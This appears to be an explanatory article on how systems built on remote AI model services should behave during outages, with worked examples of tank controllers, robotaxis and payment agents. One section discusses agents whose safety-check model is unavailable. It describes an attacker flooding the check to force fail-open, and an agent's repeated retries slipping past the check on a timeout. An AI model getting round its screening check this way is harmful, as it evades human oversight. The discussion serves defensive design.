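# Fail-safe defaults for AI-dependent systems when the model service goes down

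## What happens when a remote model stops answering

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude began returning errors to the apps and programs that reach it over the internet. Almost two and a half hours later, Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that errors were back to normal levels, but scheduled tasks could still run more than two hours late and some had not run at all.

A model service is an AI model that other systems reach over a network, together with the servers and connections that deliver its answers. Claude is one example. Voice assistants, delivery robots, hospital tools, factory controllers and software agents (programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools) can all depend on such a service without keeping their own copy of the model. The service may give no usable answer (an outage), or it may answer too late or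 too unreliably for the task (a slowdown). In either case, the system that depends on it will do something, even if it only freezes. A fail-safe default is a fallback behaviour that the designers chose beforehand for these cases, and the system is in degraded mode while it uses that fallback.

### From the device to the model and back

A controller that fills a chemical tank might send its sensor readings to a remote model every few seconds and get back a setting for the inlet valve. Each exchange passes through a chain of machines that belong to different companies, though it looks like a single step.

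The controller can crash or lose power. It can also lose access to the service, because each request carries a secret key and keys expire, and waiting does not fix that. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents at Microsoft from 2020 to 2024 and includes an alert traced to an application's expired keys.

Failures can also occur beyond the controller, in the plant's own network or on the public internet. If a cable is cut, or the lookup that turns a server's name into an address fails, the system usually receives no reply and can't tell whether the request or the answer was lost. This hardly matters for a valve setting, but it matters a good deal for an agent that has just sent a payment instruction, because the payment may have gone through.

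Many products send each request through the maker's own servers, which check the customer's account and add instructions before passing the request to the model service. If those servers fail, the product stops working even though the model service is still running, and the model provider's status page shows no problem.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes the next stage of a request's path, inside Microsoft. A gateway receives the request. A load balancer checks which machines are healthy, groups requests into batches and limits how much work can queue. An inference engine, the program that loads the model, computes the answer on graphics processors (GPUs). Providers also check who is calling, and a fault in that check can lock customers out of a model that is still running. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on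 the API* (2026) reports a 78-minute outage on 28 April 2026 that included authentication errors and affected access to the website, the programming interface (API) and the login for its coding tool.

After the model answers, the answer has to reach the controller, the controller has to read it, and whatever the answer calls for has to work. Agents are vulnerable at that last step because they use other companies' software. On 12 and 13 November 2026, a fault at Microsoft caused Claude's mail, calendar and search tools for Microsoft 365 to return errors on many requests for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic's log.

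### Five ways for the service to fail

From the controller's end, all these faults reduce to a few symptoms, and they need different handling.

A full outage is the easiest failure to recognise, at least when the service returns an error. Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025, and in 74% of them the error was code 500, the web's generic response for a server fault. They see its frequency as evidence of gaps in monitoring that let the load balancer keep sending requests to engines that could not serve them.

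During a slowdown, some answers arrive late or not at all. Chen and colleagues found that degraded performance, a category that also includes partial failures, was the most common main symptom, occurring in 49.8% of the severe incidents they studied.

The service may also refuse requests, often deliberately, because too much traffic is arriving. When bursts of work overwhelmed some of Microsoft's image and reasoning models, engineers capped the queue and throttled individual customers, and availability stabilised. For a customer over the cap, however, this is still an outage. Instant retries from thousands of devices make the overload worse, so many clients include a circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests to a failing service for a while and then tries again.

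Malformed answers are harder to catch, because the service reports success. Invalid output made up 14.5% of the severe incidents in the study by Chen and colleagues. Faulty GPUs produced gibberish, and broken content filters blocked legitimate requests or let harmful text through. A timeout won't catch these failures, so the controller has to check that every answer is in the right format, that the valve setting is between 0 and 100 percent, and that it isn't wildly different from the last one. A wrong setting that looks reasonable will pass all of those checks, and no outage plan helps with that.

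Lastly, a provider can withdraw a model permanently. Providers usually announce the date in advance, so this is the one failure that designers can schedule for. But a controller may stay in a plant for fifteen years, far longer than most models stay on sale. Retrying a retired model won't work, so somebody has to change the software.

### Two meanings of "fail-safe"

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if its failure puts it in a safe state, and a state counts as safe only while it causes no unacceptable harm. A train's air brakes are the classic example. Air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the loss of pressure applies them without anything having to detect the fault. A spring that shuts a tank's valve when the control signal disappears works the same way.

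Security designers gave the phrase another meaning. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for the principle that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They argued that wrongly denying access is a better error than wrongly granting it, partly because people find it quickly. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets in someone who should be kept out, and perhaps nobody notices.

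A system that follows this principle fails closed, meaning it blocks the action when a check or controller is unavailable. A system that fails open lets the action proceed. Engineers and security designers often mean the same thing by "fail-safe", but their meanings conflict for door locks. In the lock trade, a "fail-safe" lock opens when the power goes out so that people can escape a fire, while a "fail-secure" lock stays shut. The same conflict arises when one AI model screens an agent's actions. If the screening model goes down and the agent fails closed, it stops taking urgent and useful actions as well as harmful ones. If it fails open, it keeps acting unmonitored. So "fail-safe" is ambiguous unless the designer specifies which harm the default should prevent.

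Some systems have no safe state they can switch to immediately. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers give it several flight computers, and the others carry on when one fails. This is called fail-operational design, and it requires the system to keep working after a fault, at least until it gets somewhere safe. It's expensive, and awkward for anything built around a remote model. Systems usually call a remote model because nothing on board could do the job as well, but a fail-operational system needs something on board, or a second route to a model, that can do it well enough.

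### The time budget

Except in systems like the air brake, a fallback can't start until something detects the failure. The two main ways to detect it are heartbeats and timeouts. A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence means that the sender or the link has failed. A timeout is the longest a system waits for an answer before treating the request as failed. A heartbeat works even when no request is pending, but it may come from a part of the server that is still running while the inference engine is stuck. A timeout checks whether the controller gets the answer it needs. Most systems where a failure could do harm should have both.

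Systems that depend on a remote model cannot rely on the provider's announcements to detect an outage. On 8 November 2026 one of Claude's models failed from 08:18 to 08:32 UTC, and Anthropic posted its first notice at 08:28, ten minutes after the failure began. When ChatGPT failed on 3 September, user complaints jumped before the official entry appeared, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Providers' internal alarms can also be slow by a machine's standards. The alert with the expired keys fires when more than 4% of requests have failed over the past 60 minutes.

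Setting a timeout means choosing between false alarms and delay. On the Microsoft platform in June 2025, Ranganathan and colleagues measured half of all requests as complete within 0.28 seconds and three quarters within 0.91 seconds. A timeout of 0.91 seconds would have cut off about a quarter of all requests. Long answers are the most likely to be cut off. In one of their cases, the front of the system gave up on requests that the engine behind it went on to finish. Part of the remedy was streaming, in which the service sends each piece of an answer as soon as it is ready. Timeout errors for one customer fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% within a month. With streaming, each piece shows that the service is still working, so a client can time the gap between pieces instead of the whole answer.

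How long a wait is tolerable depends on the time to harm: the time from loss of the service until harm occurs if nothing is done. The rule is a single inequality:

detection time + switching time + time for the fallback to take effect < time to harm

Suppose the tank is nearly full with its valve open, and will overflow 40 seconds after the controller loses the model unless the valve closes. The service sends a heartbeat every 2 seconds, and the controller declares a failure after three missed beats, which takes at most 6 seconds. Switching to the fallback takes 1 second and closing the valve takes 15, so the valve is shut within 22 seconds, at least 18 seconds before the tank would overflow.

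If the service slows down but its heartbeat continues, only the timeout can catch the fault. The controller requests a new setting every 5 seconds and waits up to 8 seconds for the answer. In the worst case, the slowdown starts just after a good answer, so 5 seconds pass before the next request and 8 more before it times out. The switch and the valve bring the total to 29 seconds. One retry raises it to 37 seconds, and the valve still closes in time. A second retry raises it to 45 seconds, and the tank overflows 5 seconds before the valve has closed.

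One retry too many causes the spill in this example, although retries are sensible in most software. The example also depends on measuring time to harm at the worst moment, when the tank is nearly full, because a daily average would suggest there was plenty of time. If no timeout is both long enough to avoid constant false alarms and short enough to fit the time budget, a local controller should run the valve and the remote model should only advise. A tool that drafts letters doesn't have this problem, because its time to harm may be days.

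### What breaks, and how long repair takes

Outsiders rarely learn why a model service failed. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collected the public status reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024, and only about 6% of the reports came with an explanation written afterwards. The two Microsoft studies are valuable because they draw on internal records, but they cover only one company.

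The two studies appear to disagree on causes. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute 60% of their severe incidents to the inference engine, 20% to infrastructure such as bad machines, 16% to model configuration and 4% to operations. Chen and colleagues, who have no engine category, attribute 27.2% to infrastructure, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to code bugs, 14.1% to customer misuse and 12.7% to operator errors. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies label causes. Timeouts are the largest group of engine failures, at about 40%, and a timeout is closer to a symptom than a cause, so the 60% figure is better evidence of where failures surface than of why they happen.

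In these studies, people still found many of the faults. Monitoring caught 74% of the severe incidents of 2025 before any customer reported them. In Chen and colleagues' earlier and much broader set, people reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. If the provider's own monitors miss that many faults, a device can't assume that it will always receive an error code when something goes wrong.

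Reported repair times vary widely. In the public reports that Chu and colleagues analysed, the median incident lasted about an hour and more than 90% ended within 10 hours, while 6 to 8% lasted more than a day. These durations are counted from when the provider begins investigating, which can be some time after the trouble starts. In the ChatGPT outage of 10 April 2024, trouble began at around 17:30 and the investigation at 17:56. The team found the cause at 20:39 and then released the fix in ten minutes.

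Some incidents inside Microsoft last much longer. A quarter of the severe ones took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. Nearly all the severe incidents (96%) hit a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach one deployed model. A failure that narrow may never appear on a public status page, but it is just as bad for that endpoint's customers. Planning for the one-hour median is therefore probably too optimistic, and a fallback that stays safe for only an hour is weak.

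A system that can wait will often get its model service back without anyone's help. In 48% of the severe incidents of 2025, engineers just watched. Only 28% needed an urgent change to code or settings, although those took longer to resolve. Chen and colleagues found that 19.7% of the incidents they studied cleared up without intervention.

A system that relies on a remote model will have to wait for it fairly often. Chu and colleagues found that the main chat services and APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic had an incident every four to six days on average, mostly on weekdays and during Californian office hours.

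### Availability in hours

Availability is the share of time a service works, and percentages make it look better than it is. The table shows the hours lost in a year (8,760 hours) at two round percentages and at the 90-day figures Notebookcheck took from the providers' status pages on 4 September 2026.

| Service | Availability | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 99% | 87.6 |
| Round figure | 99.9% | 8.8 |
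| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 31.5 |
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.94% | 5.3 |
| claude.ai | 99.4% | 52.6 |
| Anthropic's API | 99.5% | 43.8 |

Devices and agents mostly use the APIs, so those rows matter most here. The figures vary. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% uptime for its API over the 90 days to 10 June, which would mean about 73 hours of downtime a year. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, which would mean less than one hour a year.

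Published availability figures can overstate the availability an individual customer gets. Chu and colleagues explain that OpenAI and others count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. Anthropic's API had 1,675 minutes of partial outage and no full outage between July 2023 and August 2024. Under this formula, that counts as 502 minutes, for an availability of 99.92%. A customer affected every time would have had about 99.7%.

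The tank controller also depends on the plant's internet connection and the maker's servers. If those two are each available 99.9% of the time, the model service is available 99.5% of the time, and they fail independently, then all three work together 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 = 99.3% of the time. The controller would be without the model for about 61 hours a year, compared with 44 if only the model service failed. The independence assumption may not hold, since separate services can fail together. Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026.

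It isn't clear that more customers and money are making AI services more reliable. Days of heavy disruption at four large AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day counts as heavy disruption when complaints from US users exceed ten times the service's median number. Some of the rise may come from user growth, since a fast-growing service crosses that threshold more easily.

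When a model service goes down, designers have five fallbacks. The system can stop or refuse to act until the service returns. It can hold its last state by reusing the most recent good answer. It can revert to simple rules that run on the device. It can switch to another model, either at a different provider or on a nearby machine. Or it can hand the model's decisions over to a person.

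## Stopping or refusing to act

The best argument for stopping is that engineers can know in advance what a stopped system will do. Once the inlet valve of the chemical tank is shut, the tank can't overfill, whatever setting the remote model would have sent next. An engineer can check this in an afternoon by cutting the signal and timing the valve. Checking a substitute controller takes far longer, because the controller has to choose a sensible setting for every combination of level, temperature and flow the plant might produce. Stopping also needs no diagnosis, since the valve closes whether the cause is an expired key or a cut cable.

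An agent that takes no actions during an outage can't take harmful ones, and its owner doesn't have to predict what a weaker substitute model would do.

### The safety trip

Chemical plants and refineries have relied for decades on safety trips, devices that automatically shut down part of a process when a measurement passes a limit. On the tank, a safety trip would have its own level sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve. An electric current holds the valve open against a spring. When the tank is 95% full, the logic unit cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the current and so closes the valve. Engineers call this design "de-energise to trip".

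Some valves need a spring that opens them rather than closes them, such as the cooling valve on a reactor that overheats without cooling water. Somebody has to decide which position is safe for each valve, and if they choose wrong, the trip itself can cause an accident.

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission govern these devices. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries. Both grade a safety function by how rarely it fails when the plant needs it. For a trip that seldom has to act, the lowest grade, safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), allows an average probability of failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. SIL 2 allows between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the scale runs up to SIL 4. For a single device, engineers often use this approximation:

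average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden dangerous faults × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests. Suppose the tank's trip develops such a fault once in 100 years on average, and staff test it every year. Its probability of failure is then 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is within SIL 2. If the ordinary controller leaves the inlet open too long once every five years, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. If staff test the trip only every five years, the tank will overflow about once in 200 years.

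This calculation assumes that the trip and the controller fail separately. If they share one valve, and half of the controller's overfills happen because that valve sticks open, the trip can't prevent those overfills and the tank overflows about once in ten years. IEC 61511 therefore calls for a trip to be separate from the ordinary control system, and independent enough that a control fault can't weaken it, unless the plant builds the control system to the same safety standard. A trip that relied on a remote model to decide whether to act would break this rule, because an outage would disable the trip and the controller together.

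Shutting the plant down whenever the model service fails could mean 60 to 90 shutdowns a year, based on Chu and colleagues' figure of one incident every four to six days and assuming each one reached the plant. Restarting is dangerous because equipment passes through unusual temperatures and pressures while staff do by hand what is normally automatic. Staff also tend to bypass a trip that often shuts the plant down needlessly. It is better for the trip to respond to the tank level, whatever the state of the model service, and for an on-site backup controller to handle the outage.

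### Stopping in lane and pulling over

SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the safe state for a self-driving car the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car must reach the minimal risk condition without a person's help when operating within the limits its maker has set. Chinese rules call the procedure for reaching this condition the minimal risk strategy.

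SAE's definition covers both a stop in the car's own lane and a longer manoeuvre that takes the car out of traffic. Stopping in lane requires working brakes and enough steering to stay on the car's path. Pulling over requires tracking nearby vehicles, finding a gap, changing lanes and recognising a place to stop. A car whose cameras have failed may only be able to stop in lane. A car that runs its driving software on board can still pull over if it has only lost its connection to a remote service.

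The difference matters because a car stopped in a live lane remains a hazard for as long as it stands there, so a stop in lane on a fast road is hardly a safe state. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane, one arrives every six seconds. At 60 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 48 metres to stop. That is easy on a clear road in daylight, but much harder at night when the van in front swerves at the last moment. Over two hours, 1,200 drivers would have to avoid the car.

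### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and the authorities sent people to the scene along with Apollo Go staff.

Police said that many cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, that nobody was hurt, and that they suspected a system failure. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) adds that the cause was still under investigation. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. The officer also said that the doors still opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic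 and phoned the police instead.

In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, passenger Lu Guanggu told Wang (2026) that his robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. A journey of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, nobody answered at customer service, and after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Baidu offered Lu a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers for 20 yuan each. Wang also describes online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

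Passengers gave different accounts of the emergency button. One said that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he needed more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), another passenger got an answer within seconds, was told that a network fault was to blame and that staff were on their way, and decided to get out and walk. Lu's car pulled off the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. A hundred cars calling the same few operators at once could explain the difference, but nobody has published call records.

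Press accounts give a more specific cause than the police did. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 数智研究社, states as fact, without naming a source, that losing contact with Baidu's cloud platform triggered the minimal risk strategy, which halted the cars where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The recorded message and the operator's explanation are better evidence, since both came from Apollo Go. Still, a call-centre explanation isn't the result of an investigation, and "network" could mean the mobile network or Baidu's own servers.

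A city transport official said on 2 April that the public would see the findings of an investigation. FintecDaily reported that, as of 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs, and had not replied to questions that a reporter sent on 26 August.

Lu's account suggests that the cars didn't have to stop where they did. If his car could leave the carriageway once somebody answered, it could probably still drive, and its software had kept it standing in traffic. Zhu said that such cars should ideally pull over to the roadside. Stopping on the spot is the simplest choice, but on an elevated road it is nearly the worst. Cars often lose their signal in tunnels and under bridges, so a designer has to decide how long a car may drive without a link and where it should go when that time runs out.

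The stoppage led Beijing to suspend all new permits for autonomous driving within weeks, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting tests or expanding to new cities, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Authorisations had resumed by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go had suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April, and by 3 August passengers could order its cars again in three districts. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on suburban roads, away from the crowded centre, and reports that some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

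### What China's new standard requires

A Chinese draft rule from February 2026, seven weeks before the Wuhan stoppage, addressed where cars should stop. It would have required a level 3 car to move to a place where it does not hinder traffic if its driver ignored a request to take over, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). The final version, GB 44721-2026, is the country's first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. The authorities issued it on 30 July, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking.

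Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told the state news agency Xinhua that a level 3 car should stop at the side of the road and a level 4 car in a safe area, and that neither should obstruct traffic (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). Sun called the level 4 requirement stricter. The cars that blocked Wuhan's roads would not have met that requirement. However, Sun described this as the aim of the manoeuvre, which leaves open what a car should do when its steering is broken and it can't reach the roadside.

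It is less clear how the standard treats lost communication, though the draft that the industry ministry put forward for approval in June did address it. In *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”*, written for the newspaper National Business Daily, 刘 (2026) reported that under the draft a level 4 system may not depend on remote assistance to drive and must keep performing the whole driving task while receiving it. 数智研究社 reads the same draft as requiring the car to work out a reasonable response with its on-board system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote staff.

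The final text became public at the end of August. Both 新浪汽车's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标* (2026) and TechNode list remote assistance among its subjects, but neither gives the wording, so the June draft is the better guide to that clause. If the clause is unchanged, a lost link does not justify stopping in a traffic lane, although the word "reasonable" lets the manufacturer choose between finishing the trip and pulling over at the next safe place. Either choice requires more software and testing than braking does, so the rule sacrifices some of the simplicity that made stopping attractive.

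### When an agent's safety check is down

Developers of software agents face a similar choice. Many use a second AI model, or a set of rules on a server, to check each action before the agent carries it out. The check might look for payments to unknown accounts or private data in an outgoing email. If the check returns no result, the agent can fail closed or fail open.

The case for failing closed is strongest when an action is hard to undo. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and a model screens the invoices for forgeries. Holding payments during a three-hour outage will annoy few people, while money sent to a fraudster may never come back. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults also applies, since somebody will complain about a blocked payment but perhaps nobody will notice a fraudulent one.

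There is also a good case for failing open. An agent that stops whenever its check goes down loses working time to the check's outages as well as its own. Staff who lose an afternoon's work to a broken filter may switch it off and forget to switch it back on, so a three-hour outage could leave the agent unsupervised for a month. Some actions are also urgent. Suppose an agent monitors the home of an elderly woman who lives alone, and texts her neighbour when the sensors suggest a fall. A screening model checks each text for false alarms and private details. If that model is down and the text waits three hours, the woman may spend those hours on the floor.

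A rough calculation shows why the two examples come out differently. Let *p* be the share of actions that the check would rightly have blocked, *H* the harm when one of them goes through, and *D* the cost of holding back a legitimate action. Blocking is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If one invoice in 1,000 is forged and the average loss is $2,000, letting payments through costs an average of $2 each. If one delayed payment in 100 incurs a $20 late fee, holding payments costs about 20 cents each, so the agent should block them. For the fall alarm, if one text in five is false and wastes $100 of the neighbour's time, sending texts costs an average of $20 each. If one real fall in 20 does an extra $100,000 of harm when help comes late, holding the texts costs about $4,000 each. The figures are invented, but even if the $4,000 were 100 times too high, the agent should still send the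 text.

In closer cases, the right choice depends on whether *p*, the share of actions that are harmful, stays the same during an outage, and often it won't. An attacker who knows that an agent fails open can flood the check with traffic until it stops answering, then submit a forged invoice. An agent that retries a blocked action many times may also eventually hit a timeout and get through by accident. Suppose an agent emails customers, one email in 1,000 would do $500 of damage, and delaying an email costs $2. In an ordinary outage, letting an email through unchecked costs 50 cents on average, so failing open looks right. If an attack raises the share of bad emails to one in 100, the average cost rises to $5 and failing open is wrong. Designers should therefore estimate *p* for an outage that somebody caused on purpose. For most agents, the risk of such an outage is reason enough to fail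 closed by default and allow exceptions one at a time.

An exception needs limits that the agent can't change. If the agent could label any message an emergency, anyone who tricked it could get any message out. The fall alarm can work with a fixed recipient, fixed wording and a cap of perhaps three texts an hour, and an ordinary program can enforce these limits without a model. The program should also log each unchecked text so that the screening model can read it later.

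Held actions can cause trouble when the check comes back. If an accountant paid an urgent invoice by hand during the outage, releasing the queue will pay it again. Each held action should expire after a while, and the agent should look at the account again before it pays.

Stopping halfway through a job can be worse than either finishing it or never starting. If an agent switches off an old server, and the service that checks its actions goes down before the agent can start the new one, customers have no server. Developers can avoid this by having the service approve the whole sequence before the agent begins, including the steps that would undo it. The approval has to be limited to those exact steps, or the agent could use it to take actions that were never checked.

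### When stopping moves the danger to others

Stopping works well when the danger comes from the machine's own activity and nobody needs the space it occupies or the work it does. A paused payment agent meets these conditions for a few hours. The tank does too, if the equipment upstream can tolerate a closed valve. If it can't, the liquid backs up and spills in another part of the plant.

A needless trip at the tank costs its owner some lost production, so the owner has good reason to get the design right. In Wuhan, passengers, the drivers behind them and the police bore the consequences, as San Francisco's emergency crews did when a power cut stalled Waymo's robotaxis there in December 2025. According to FintecDaily, Apollo Go's terms of service, updated on 18 August, list network faults and lost communication among the known risks and treat ordering a ride as accepting them. But other drivers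 who come across a stopped robotaxi have not accepted those risks. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations that happen while the automated system is driving, which would give them a stronger reason to care where their cars stop.

The danger also grows with the number of machines that stop together. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Shanghai's new rules for driverless test vehicles, which took effect on 30 October, require operators to send staff to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. An operator can manage that for one car, but if 100 cars stop at once and each of ten crews needs half an hour per car, the last passenger waits about five hours. An operator whose whole fleet could lose its link at once therefore needs cars that can get off the road without help.

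## Holding the last state

When the remote model becomes unavailable, the tank's controller can keep following the last good instruction it received instead of stopping. If that instruction set the inlet valve to 40% open, the valve stays at 40% until the service returns.

Holding the last state avoids a sudden change, and the controller doesn't have to diagnose the fault or work out a new setting. Holding suits slow processes when the interruption is short. The level in a tank that takes hours to fill barely changes during a two-minute interruption, while shutting its valve would disturb everything upstream.

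Ed Marszal, a safety consultant, told the trade magazine Control that he would set all of a plant's controllers to hold their last valid output. The magazine's article gives a rough argument for this. After a controller fails, the process may stay steady, drift away from its limit or drift towards it. Only the last is dangerous, so an automatic shutdown would be needless about two times in three. Needless shutdowns can do harm. For example, venting a steam system in midwinter could leave the crew thawing out the plant for a week.

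The two-thirds figure assumes that all three outcomes are equally likely, which is doubtful for any particular machine. For example, a tank with a blocked outlet and an open inlet can only fill. The advice also relies on a separate safety trip to catch the bad cases. The same article describes a fired heater whose controller failed while its output cards still had power. The cards held the fuel valves at their last opening, and the furnace overheated and needed extensive repairs.

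### When holding beats doing nothing

Control engineers have studied a mathematical version of this choice, in which a remote controller sends commands over an unreliable link. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares repeating the last command with setting the actuator's input to zero whenever a message is lost. Holding makes sense because the right command is probably close to the last one. But as a system settles down, the right command eventually becomes zero, so repeating an old correction may push the system too far.

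Schenato found that neither method always wins, even in systems with a single variable. The better choice depends on how often messages go missing and how heavily the designer weighs errors against the effort of correcting them. *Optimal Control of Systems with Multichannel Packet Loss* (Casbolt, Jones and Esnaola, 2019) summarises later work that found setting the input to zero does better when losses are frequent or when the designer gives little weight to the effort of strong corrections.

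These results apply better to slowdowns than to outages, because Schenato treats each loss as an independent coin toss and an outage is a long unbroken run of losses. His stability limit is still useful. Suppose an error grows by a factor *a* at every step without a correction, as it does in a balancing robot that starts to tip. In a one-variable system, neither method can keep the error under control unless

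share of messages lost < 1 ÷ *a*²

This is because each missed step multiplies the square of the error by *a*². Even if every message that arrives removes the error completely, messages must arrive often enough to offset that growth. With *a* = 1.5, the share of missed messages must stay below 44%. In an outage the share is 100%, so no system that runs away by itself can rely on holding for long. The tank is a milder case because its level drifts at a steady rate while inflow and outflow differ, so a designer can calculate how long the hold is safe.

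### Valves that stay put

How a valve responds to losing power depends on its design. Electric valves typically stay in their last position, according to the textbook page *Valve Failure Modes*. Some valves that run on compressed air have a large spring that drives them fully open or fully shut when the air pressure is lost. These valves need an extra device to trap the air inside and lock them in place, as Instrumentation Tools' *How to Select Control Valve Failure Mode* explains. Air-driven valves that have no spring and use air to move in both directions tend to stay where they are when the air fails, but some drift.

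Many electric valves without a battery hold their last position when they lose power. Water and Wastewater's *Fail Positions* describes this as acceptable for the valve that controls air to a sewage treatment basin, but not for a safety shut-off valve.

An outage at a model service doesn't cut off power or air, so the spring never acts and the response depends on a software setting. Rockwell Automation's *Configure output states on a analog output module* describes two choices for a fault: hold the last value or go to a value that the engineer enters. GE's *FVP110 Maintenance Manual* lists hold as the factory setting for its valve controller, so the controller will hold unless someone changes the setting, and the engineer may not know this.

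### Keeping a target or keeping a position

Long before language models, industrial plants used remote computers, called optimisers, to calculate better settings for their local controllers. A local controller usually works by feedback, comparing a measurement, such as a tank's level, with a setpoint (the target value) and moving a valve to close the gap.

Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for industrial controllers, describes two ways for a remote computer to control a valve. The computer can send a setpoint to the local controller, which adjusts the valve to meet it, or it can send the valve position directly. Either way, the computer has to keep sending fresh values, which act as a heartbeat. If none arrives within a limit called the shed time, the controller stops taking commands from the computer. A controller that was receiving setpoints switches to automatic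 mode, in which it keeps the last setpoint and continues adjusting the valve. A controller that was receiving positions switches to manual mode, and the valve stays where it is until somebody moves it.

Suppose a tank's setpoint is 60% full, its inlet valve is 40% open, and a pump downstream slows, so less liquid leaves. If the system holds the setpoint, the local controller detects the rising level and closes the valve a little. If it holds the valve position instead, the valve stays 40% open and the tank keeps filling. A remote model should therefore send setpoints wherever a local controller can follow them. This gives up some fine control, but a lost connection then affects only the quality of the target.

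Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes two options for recovery. The controller can return to the remote computer automatically when fresh values resume, or stay local until a person switches it back. Automatic return saves work, but if the service kept failing and recovering, the controller would switch back and forth.

Feedback control depends on its sensor's readings. In Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), John Rezabek describes the start-up of a heater whose fuel varied greatly in strength. The temperature rose past the top of the sensor's configured range, so the controller treated the reading as faulty, switched to manual and held its last output. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and in the rush nobody noticed that the controller was in manual. The feature is reasonable, since a broken thermometer shouldn't make a controller cut the fuel. But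 a hold is dangerous if nobody knows about it, so the switch to manual should set off an alarm.

A frozen sensor is worse, because the process looks steady. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, a petrol tank was filling at 550 cubic metres an hour when its level gauge stopped moving at around 3.00 a.m. The tank should have been full by 5.20, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls*. Pumping continued, the tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded. A separate high-level switch was meant to shut down filling automatically, according to the British regulators' report, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, but it did not work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that staff had seen the gauge stick at least 14 times in about three months before the accident. A controller using that gauge to hold a setpoint would also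 have left the valve open, so it needs a second check, such as an alarm when the level stays flat while liquid is flowing in.

### How long a hold stays safe

For a held position, the calculation is short:

safe holding time = margin to the limit ÷ fastest drift

If a tank is 60% full, its limit is 90% and the net inflow is 0.5 percentage points a minute, the margin is 30 points and holding the last state is safe for 60 minutes. The 60 minutes start at the model's last good answer, because the tank level has been rising since then.

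The formula uses the fastest drift the tank could reach during the outage, and 0.5 points a minute may only be the current rate. If the outlet pump could stop, which would raise the net inflow to 1.5 points a minute, the safe time falls to 20 minutes. The designer also has to leave time for the action that follows the hold. Closing the valve takes seconds, but if an operator needs ten minutes to reach the tank, the hold can last only ten minutes.

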